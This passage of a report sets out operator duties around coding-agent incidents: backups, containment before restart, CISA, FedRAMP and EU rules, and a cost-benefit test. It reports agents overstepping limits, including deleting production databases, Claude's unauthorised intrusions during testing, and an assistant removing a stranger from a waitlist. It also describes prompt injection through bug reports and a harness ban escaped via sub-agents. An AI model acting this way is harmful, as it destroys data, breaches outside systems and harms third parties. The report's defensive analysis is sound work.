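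An alert rule that looked for words such as "delete" could easily have missed this, because the agent had asked for a comparison. A rule based on the target might have caught it, because a routine comparison doesn't need write access to the live database. A separate test database would have prevented the loss. Once the tables were empty, the data could be recovered only from copies.

A backup is safe only if the agent cannot delete it. At PocketOS, the backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume they were meant to protect. The operator should keep at least one set of backups in a separate account, under a credential that no agent or developer laptop holds. The system that makes the backups needs permission to add new ones, but not to delete old ones. Many storage services can also lock a backup for a fixed period, during which even an administrator cannot delete it. Replication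 cannot replace backups because it also copies deletions.

How often to copy a database depends on how much data the business can accept losing. If a shop takes 600 orders a day and copies its database every night, a deletion at a random moment loses 300 orders on average and up to 600. Many databases can also save a running record of every change. The team can then restore the nightly copy and replay the changes up to just before the deletion, losing almost nothing.

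How long to keep copies depends on how long people take to notice damage. They will notice an emptied table within minutes, but may take longer to notice that an agent has altered delivery addresses. If nobody notices for two months, as with the police tip, and the shop keeps copies for 30 days, every copy will contain the altered addresses. Keeping a few monthly copies for a year would preserve the correct addresses at little cost, but the shop must then make sure that restoring one doesn't bring back customer records it was legally required to erase.

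Delaying deletion gives people time to object before data is gone. Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting data on request, but a request made at six on a Friday evening would take effect at six on Sunday, before most offices open. A week is safer, and each pending deletion should trigger a message to someone other than the person or agent that requested it. The agent must not have permission to skip the delay. Such a delay would probably not have helped the developer using Opus 5, because the tool emptied the tables from inside the database and sent no deletion request to the hosting service.

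Many companies find out whether their backups work only when they need them. A backup job can finish every night without errors and still leave out a table or produce a copy that nobody has the key to decrypt. A proper test restores the data into an empty, separate environment, starts the application on it, compares the number of records and the latest order with the live system, and measures how long all this takes. Such a test could also have helped in the Opus 5 case. Rebuilding an empty database from the project's saved files would have produced one with two tables missing, so the developer would have learned that the files were out of date before depending on them.

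In a real incident, the shop's team can restore last night's copy of the database alongside the live one and move back only the missing rows. The team shouldn't replace the live database with the copy, because that would erase every order placed since the copy was made. It should also rebuild the agent's machine from a clean image, since malware can hide in an agent's settings.

### Before the agent starts again

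Once the orders are restored and the keys replaced, operators face pressure to switch the agent back on. The seventh of the ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment first. It is probably the most important one for an operator, because restoring a system also restores whatever weakness let the agent do the damage.

At the shop, the weakness was a production database key on the build server. To strengthen containment, the team would remove that key and give the agent one that opens only the test database. To verify the fix, they would use the agent's new credential to attempt the same deletion on a disposable copy of the production setup and confirm that the database rejects it. Rerunning the agent on its original task without a problem is much weaker evidence, because the agent may make a different choice this time. The team should also look for other routes to the same data,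 such as a pipeline job with its own key.

A new line in the agent's instructions or a newer model doesn't count as containment, because the agent could still delete the orders.

The person most inconvenienced by a pause shouldn't decide when to resume. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, executives should be more personally involved in pausing and restarting work, after being told the risks. Operators should not apply this too literally to pausing, because an engineer who has to wake an executive before stopping an agent will stop it too late. A workable approach is to let anyone on duty pause the agent but require a senior person to decide whether to restart it.

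Written conditions help that decision withstand pressure. After Claude's unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its previous role. The shop's conditions could be short: the old key no longer works, the attempted deletion fails, and someone receives the alert. The agent can then start with read-only access and get the rest back in stages.

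### When the damage is to someone else

A backup restores only the operator's own data, not data an agent has changed in someone else's system. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) notes that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not reverse it. ASD advises having a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other people or outside services.

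Ariel Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance neglects people in that customer's position and leaves them "dangerously exposed". The guidance does ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But it is voluntary and addresses the companies that run the agents, so outsiders still depend on those companies to notice an incident, work out who was affected and choose to tell them.

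Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. But it discovered the January break-in only in August, about seven months later. A company can do little to protect itself from an intrusion it doesn't know about. Rijo mentions that the operator of da.gd, one of the link-shortening services Claude used, itself contacted Anthropic.

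Operators can include their company's name and a contact address in an agent's web requests, so that a site owner who sees something odd knows whom to ask. If operators also log the destination and time of every request, they can answer the site owner's question without searching millions of transcripts.

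## What organisations are required to do after a disclosure

When someone publishes a flaw in a coding agent, an operator's duties depend on its sector, location and customers. Two companies running the same version of the agent may have quite different obligations, and some operators have no fixed deadline.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. Law applies whether or not an operator agrees to it, while contract and certification terms apply to companies that accept them to win business. Official guidance, such as the ten federal practices for agent incidents, is voluntary, as is good practice that a company adopts for itself, such as Amazon's peer review for production access.

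In the United States, CISA has issued a binding directive to federal agencies. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for those agencies, has written matching terms for providers. The European Union has several overlapping laws: the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for finance, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have published joint guidance on AI agents.

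| Instrument | Who is bound | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directive | US federal civilian agencies | A flaw with a CVE number on an agency system | A fix by a deadline, sometimes with a check for compromise |
| FedRAMP terms | Certified cloud providers | Any weakness the provider detects | Evaluation, then mitigation or a fix |
| NIS2 implementing rules | Cloud, managed-service and some other digital providers | A new patch, or a significant change in risk | A patch or other measures, and an updated risk assessment |
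| DORA technical standard | Financial firms | A vulnerability in their systems | Patches and other mitigations, in order of priority |
| GDPR Article 32 | Organisations that process personal data | Nothing specific; the duty is continuous | Security that suits the risk, with regular testing |
| Cyber Resilience Act reporting | Vendors | Evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Reports to authorities and notice to users |
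| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | Failures and unexpected behaviour | Less access and autonomy for the agent |

### CISA's deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is a binding operational directive, a compulsory order to federal civilian agencies. CISA issued it on 10 June, and agencies must meet its deadlines from 7 December 2026. It exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It does not directly bind contractors, but agencies must check whether their contracts need changes, so a company that runs systems for an agency may have to meet the same deadlines under its next contract.

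The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the affected system publicly exposed, meaning that untrusted outsiders can reach it over a public network?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list of flaws that attackers are known to have used?
3. Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
4. Does the attack give total control of the flawed software, or reveal everything on the system?

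Each agency has to answer the first question itself, but CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE. The table condenses the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. "Partial" and "total" are answers to the fourth question.

| | Not automatable, partial | Not automatable, total | Automatable, partial | Automatable, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
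| Not on KEV list, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not on KEV list, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| On KEV list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| On KEV list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

"Next upgrade" means the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. CISA found that only 1% of vulnerability instances at one agency needed a fix within three days. Tenable reports that over 60% of the agency's instances could wait for the next upgrade.

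Deadlines get shorter when a flaw is added to the KEV list and longer when the affected system is taken off the internet. Forward Networks' *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04* explains that the deadline is counted from when CISA lists the flaw or when the flaw appears on the agency's monitoring dashboard, whichever comes first.

The "check" in the table is what CISA calls forensic triage, an examination of whether an attacker got in before the fix. CISA's accompanying guidance recommends a schedule for it, summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*:

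| Hours after the KEV listing | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw needs the check, and set up communications that don't depend on affected systems |
| 2–24 | Save evidence that switching off the machine would erase, then patch |
| 6–24 | Contain the affected systems without destroying evidence |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
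| 48–72 | Report the findings and decide what to do next |

Saving evidence before patching a coding agent makes sense because installing an update usually requires a restart, which erases what the session held in memory. Checking for unauthorised access can also reveal a breach that happened before the patch. If the online shop had checked when it patched its build server, it might have discovered the theft of its cloud key two weeks sooner.

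CISA was already setting deadlines this short in the autumn. DiMolfetta (2026) reported one on Tuesday 27 October in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. PHP is a programming language used by many websites. It was unclear at the time how many attacks had succeeded.

A three-day limit is very short when the median time to fix a KEV flaw is 43 days. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. CISA recommends the directive's risk-based approach to other organisations but doesn't require it.

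### Developer laptops and flaws with no CVE

The directive fits coding agents poorly. It counts a developer's laptop as unexposed if outsiders can't connect to it, even though an attacker can still reach the agent through content the agent loads.

If a federal developer's coding agent has a flaw that gives an attacker total control, the agency's deadline depends on whether attackers can automate the attack and whether the flaw is known to have been exploited. Before any known attack, the agency has 60 days to fix a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically, and can leave any other until the next upgrade. Once CISA adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, the agency has three days, with a check, or 14 days if attackers can't automate the attack. The agency may therefore have no urgent deadline until someone else has been attacked.

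The question about control covers only the flawed software and the information on its machine, not the other systems that the machine's keys give access to. A laptop with only test data gets the same deadline as one with a key to the production database. Moving that key off the laptop would greatly reduce the possible damage, but it would not change any of the four answers, so the directive would not extend the agency's deadline.

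Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust makes a related criticism in SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, calling the directive "narrowly focused on CVE prioritization". Greene argues that defenders can't patch everything but can remove excess privileges, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw gains nothing useful. BeyondTrust sells software for managing privileged access, but the criticism seems right for coding agents.

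A flaw with no CVE number has no deadline under the directive, because CISA identifies flaws on the KEV list by CVE number and publishes its other answers only for CVEs. Aonan Guan's findings about three vendors' pipeline tools never received CVE numbers, so they could not have triggered a deadline. The same is true of the attack on Copilot's command-line agent, which GitHub declined to treat as a vulnerability.

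It is less clear what agencies should do about a flaw that has a CVE but no patch. Wiley Rein reads CISA's guidance as making patching the default remedy and not addressing flaws that have no patch. 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, an article on the technology news site iThome, reports that for the most serious flaws, agencies may also disable the affected system or take it off the internet. On that reading, an agency could deal with an unpatched coding agent by uninstalling it.

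### FedRAMP's wider definition

FedRAMP's new rules apply to cloud providers from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026) lets providers keep their certification under a corrective plan during a grace period that ends on 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

These rules separate remediation, which eliminates a flaw, from mitigation, which reduces its risk. Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a provider rates the harm a flaw could do to agencies, up to N5 for severe effects on more than one agency. The provider should then lower that rating within a set time, by either remediating or mitigating the flaw.

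For example, a company might sell a hosted coding agent to several agencies under a Class C certification. A researcher finds a flaw in the agent, and the company rates it N5 because the agent holds a key that can delete records from every agency. If attackers are likely to exploit the flaw using data from the internet, the company should lower the rating within two days of completing its evaluation. Revoking the key might remove the worst of the risk and lower the rating to N2, for which the limit is 48 days. The company would then have several weeks to test and install a patch.

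Expectations are stricter for flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, which providers should remediate by CISA's deadline even after fully mitigating them. FedRAMP's June notice allows exceptions for valid technical reasons.

FedRAMP's definition of exposure also suits coding agents better. In its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), a flaw is internet-reachable if data from the internet can trigger it, even on a machine with no internet connection. The example given is SQL injection against a private database behind a website. A coding agent that reads a public issue is exposed in much the same way.

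A provider can stop treating a flaw as internet-reachable once it blocks harmful data before the vulnerable system processes it. Blocking works for attacks with a recognisable form, but not for planted instructions.

Unless providers have evidence otherwise, they must assume that attackers can automate an attack. They should also consider how much privilege an attacker could gain, which partly addresses Greene's criticism of CISA's four questions.

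FedRAMP counts out-of-date statements about a provider's own controls as vulnerabilities, along with CVEs. If a provider states in its security record that its coding agents cannot reach customer data, and a published flaw shows that they can, the provider has to correct the mismatch. This is the most relevant rule for access decisions, and of the binding rules and certification terms covered here, it comes closest to requiring a review of controls after a disclosure.

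Some weaknesses have no complete fix. A provider that won't fully mitigate or remediate one within 192 days must list it as an accepted vulnerability and explain why. A provider whose agent remains open to planted instructions would therefore have to justify that risk to its government customers. These rules cover the cloud service the provider sells, so they presumably apply to an employee's coding agent only if the agent can affect that service.

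### European duties

The four European laws apply to coding agents as they would to other software, though none mentions them by name. Most of these laws leave operators to decide how, if at all, to change their controls in response to a new flaw.

A 2024 implementing regulation sets out the detailed NIS2 rules for cloud services, data centres, managed service providers, online marketplaces and a few similar businesses. These companies must install security patches within a reasonable time and test them before using them in production. When no patch is available, they must take additional measures and accept the remaining risk. They may decline a patch if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, but they must document why.

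The same regulation requires companies to review their risk assessments at least once a year and after significant incidents or changes in risk. A flaw that exposed production systems through a coding agent could count as such a change, but the company decides whether it does. The rules probably wouldn't cover the online shop if it sells only its own goods, but they would cover a marketplace that hosts other sellers.

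Article 10 of DORA's technical standard requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have procedures for managing vulnerabilities, including automated scanning. They must base how often they scan each system on how they have classified it and on its overall risk, according to the text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 10*. Firms must also prioritise patches and other mitigation measures for the flaws they find.

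Springlex's *Article 10 Vulnerability and patch management* (2024) defines a vulnerability to include a weakness in a "process or control" as well as in a system. A bank that lets one developer approve an agent's changes to payment records could therefore have a vulnerability even if the agent has no defect. An automated scanner would probably miss it, because scanners mostly compare software versions with lists of known flaws.

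GDPR Article 32 covers many operators, including most online shops with European customers. An organisation that processes personal data must have security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the cost and the current state of technology, and a process for regularly testing whether its measures work. Article 32 sets no patching deadline and names no specific event that requires action. But if an operator learns that its agent can leak customer data and leaves the agent's access unchanged, it may struggle to explain why its security is still appropriate.

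The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds manufacturers, which for coding agents means vendors. According to Microchip's *In Case of Incident*, the Act's reporting duties took full effect on 11 September 2026. When a vendor learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. This could give operators notice before a patch exists.

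But the reporting duty applies only when there is evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger it by itself. The authorities might therefore receive no report about a flaw like those in the EMBRACE research, even while it remains unfixed.

More of the Act applies from December 2027. The text that Prighter reproduces requires manufacturers to have policies for handling vulnerabilities reported from inside or outside the company. Once they release a security update, they must generally publish information about the flaw it fixes. Silent fixes, such as Cursor's on 1 October, should then become rarer in products sold in the EU.

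### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies and published by ASD's ACSC, is the guidance most directly about AI agents, but it has no legal force. It covers AI agents in general and recommends never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

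Operators should start an agent with little access and autonomy and increase both gradually. They should keep evaluating the agent and roll back its autonomy and access when it fails. The agencies also recommend automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

One of the guidance's scenarios shows why permissions need more than one review. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems and checks the permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Updating the tool would remove that way in, but the agent would still have more access than it needed.

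The agencies advise operators to reduce an agent's access when it fails or behaves unexpectedly. A published flaw does not necessarily meet that condition, because an agent with a serious flaw can run for a year without problems. But the agencies also advise operators to reassess agents continuously as threats change, and a new disclosure would be an obvious reason to do so.

Many companies already use coding agents far more freely than this. AI was responsible for about 90% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied, and a quarter of the interactive Claude Code sessions Anthropic counted started with permission checks bypassed. Some of that work surely happened in isolated environments, where bypassing the checks is reasonable, but it is hard to believe all of it was low-risk and non-sensitive.

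Much of the risk from a coding agent comes from its access and from how its code reaches production. Taken literally, the advice to stick to low-risk tasks would rule out a lot of useful programming, such as fixing the checkout code that an online shop's customers depend on. If the agent has only test data and a second person reviews its code, the shop can get most of the benefit while keeping the risk fairly low. An agent running on a laptop with live production keys is much harder to reconcile with the advice, even if its task is trivial.

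### Whether new controls should be mandatory

Patching promptly should arguably be enough to satisfy an operator's duties in most cases. Many flaws are narrow, and installing the fix removes them completely. New controls can block legitimate work and may have flaws of their own. Building them also takes time away from patching, which organisations already do too slowly.

A rule requiring new controls after every disclosure would probably waste a lot of effort. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company that uses five agents, each with two disclosures a month, would face 120 disclosures a year. A full access review for each one, at ten hours per review, would take 1,200 hours. If the company instead took 15 minutes to decide whether each disclosure needed a full review, and one in ten did, the total would be 150 hours.

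Such a rule might not even produce better controls. A company can satisfy a vague duty to "strengthen safeguards" by adding another approval prompt, which busy developers will soon click through.

A patch does not remove excess access, and some risks have no patch. If operators were required only to patch, their duties would also depend on the vendor's decisions. GitHub, for example, declined to treat the Copilot attack as a vulnerability, but the production secrets on developers' laptops were still at risk.

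These are good reasons for an operator to change its controls, but they don't explain why a law or contract should require it to, since a company that would suffer from a breach already has an incentive to prevent one. The better argument for a requirement is that other people often bear much of the loss. The car rental companies that relied on PocketOS, for example, had no say in where it kept its token.

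A control is worth its cost if the reduction in the yearly chance of a breach, multiplied by the loss from a breach, exceeds the control's yearly cost. Suppose keeping agents away from live data would cost the online shop $12,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a breach by 5 percentage points. A breach would cost the shop $100,000 and its customers $400,000.

| Whose losses count | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Worth it? |
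|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's only | $5,000 | $12,000 | No |
| The shop's and its customers' | $25,000 | $12,000 | Yes |

An organisation that considers only its own losses would reject a control that saves twice what it costs when most of the savings go to others. But if the agent could reach only a test database, rebuilding it might cost a few hundred dollars, and the control wouldn't be worth buying even after counting everyone's losses. The argument for a mandatory rule is therefore much stronger for agents with access to production than for coding agents in general.

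Nobody seems to have measured whether operators that reassess their controls after disclosures have fewer incidents than those that only patch. Without that evidence, it is easier to justify requiring operators to decide whether their controls need to change than requiring them to make a change. An operator with agents in production could be required to record, for each disclosure, whether its existing controls are still adequate and why, and to act only if they aren't. FedRAMP's rule about out-of-date control statements works roughly this way, though it doesn't mention agents.

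### Three invented disclosures

An operator can decide whether a patch is enough by checking whether the flaw disproves an assumption behind the agent's access, for example that a permission check in the harness or a limit on a key would keep the access safe. If it does, the operator has to change the access or find another safeguard to rely on. Otherwise, the patch is probably enough.

Imagine that the online shop has not yet done the access review described earlier. Its agent can read and edit the checkout project. It also reads customers' bug reports and the live database, so that it can diagnose faults. The shop's records list three assumptions behind this arrangement:

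- The agent may read any file in the checkout project.
- The harness prevents the agent from changing live data.
- The model ignores instructions in bug reports.

Three disclosures then arrive in the same month.

| Disclosure | Vendor's fix | Was an assumption false? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sometimes opens the wrong file when two in the same project have similar names | Version 4.7 | No | Install the fix and confirm the version |
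| The harness does not apply its ban on database changes to sub-agents | Version 4.8 | Yes | Install the fix and give the agent a database account that cannot write |
| Text in a bug report can make the agent send data to an outsider | None; the vendor declines the report | Yes | Replace live data with test data |

The wrong-file bug is a nuisance, but it gives the agent no access that the shop hadn't already accepted. That would not be true if the shop had assumed that the agent would never open a particular secrets file in that project.

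The failed ban on database changes is harder to classify. The shop was relying on one check to protect every customer order and now knows that this check can fail, so there is a case for doing more than relying on version 4.8, even though that version arguably makes the assumption true again. Creating a database account without write permission takes little work, and it would still protect the orders if the harness had another flaw.

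A second shop might have used such an account from the beginning. The disclosure would not contradict its assumption, because the database would have rejected the changes anyway. That shop could just install the patch. The vendor's severity score can't determine what each shop needs to do, because it doesn't reflect the shop's other controls.

The shop has no patch to install for the planted-instruction risk, so it can only decide whether to change the agent's access. Cutting off the agent's access to bug reports would help only partly, because the live database also contains text that customers typed, such as delivery notes. Using test data instead of the live database removes both that text and the records worth stealing. If the agent has to work with live data, the shop could block it from sending anything outside.

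The three disclosures would also lead to different duties under the rules above. If the shop were a federal agency, CISA's directive would set deadlines for the first two, provided they had CVE numbers, but would not cover the third. A FedRAMP provider would have to evaluate the third as well, and a company covered by the NIS2 rules would have to take other measures because no patch was available. The Five Eyes agencies would probably tell the shop not to give the agent live customer data in the first place.

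The test doesn't determine whether anyone has already exploited a flaw, so the shop has to investigate that separately. For the failed ban, it should search the database log for changes made by sub-agents while the flawed version was running. If an attacker used a flaw to copy the shop's keys, the shop could need new ones even if the flaw contradicts no assumption.

The test works only if the operator has recorded specific assumptions, such as "The database refuses changes from this account", which the shop can check by trying to change a test record. "The agent is secure" is too vague, because almost any disclosure would contradict it.
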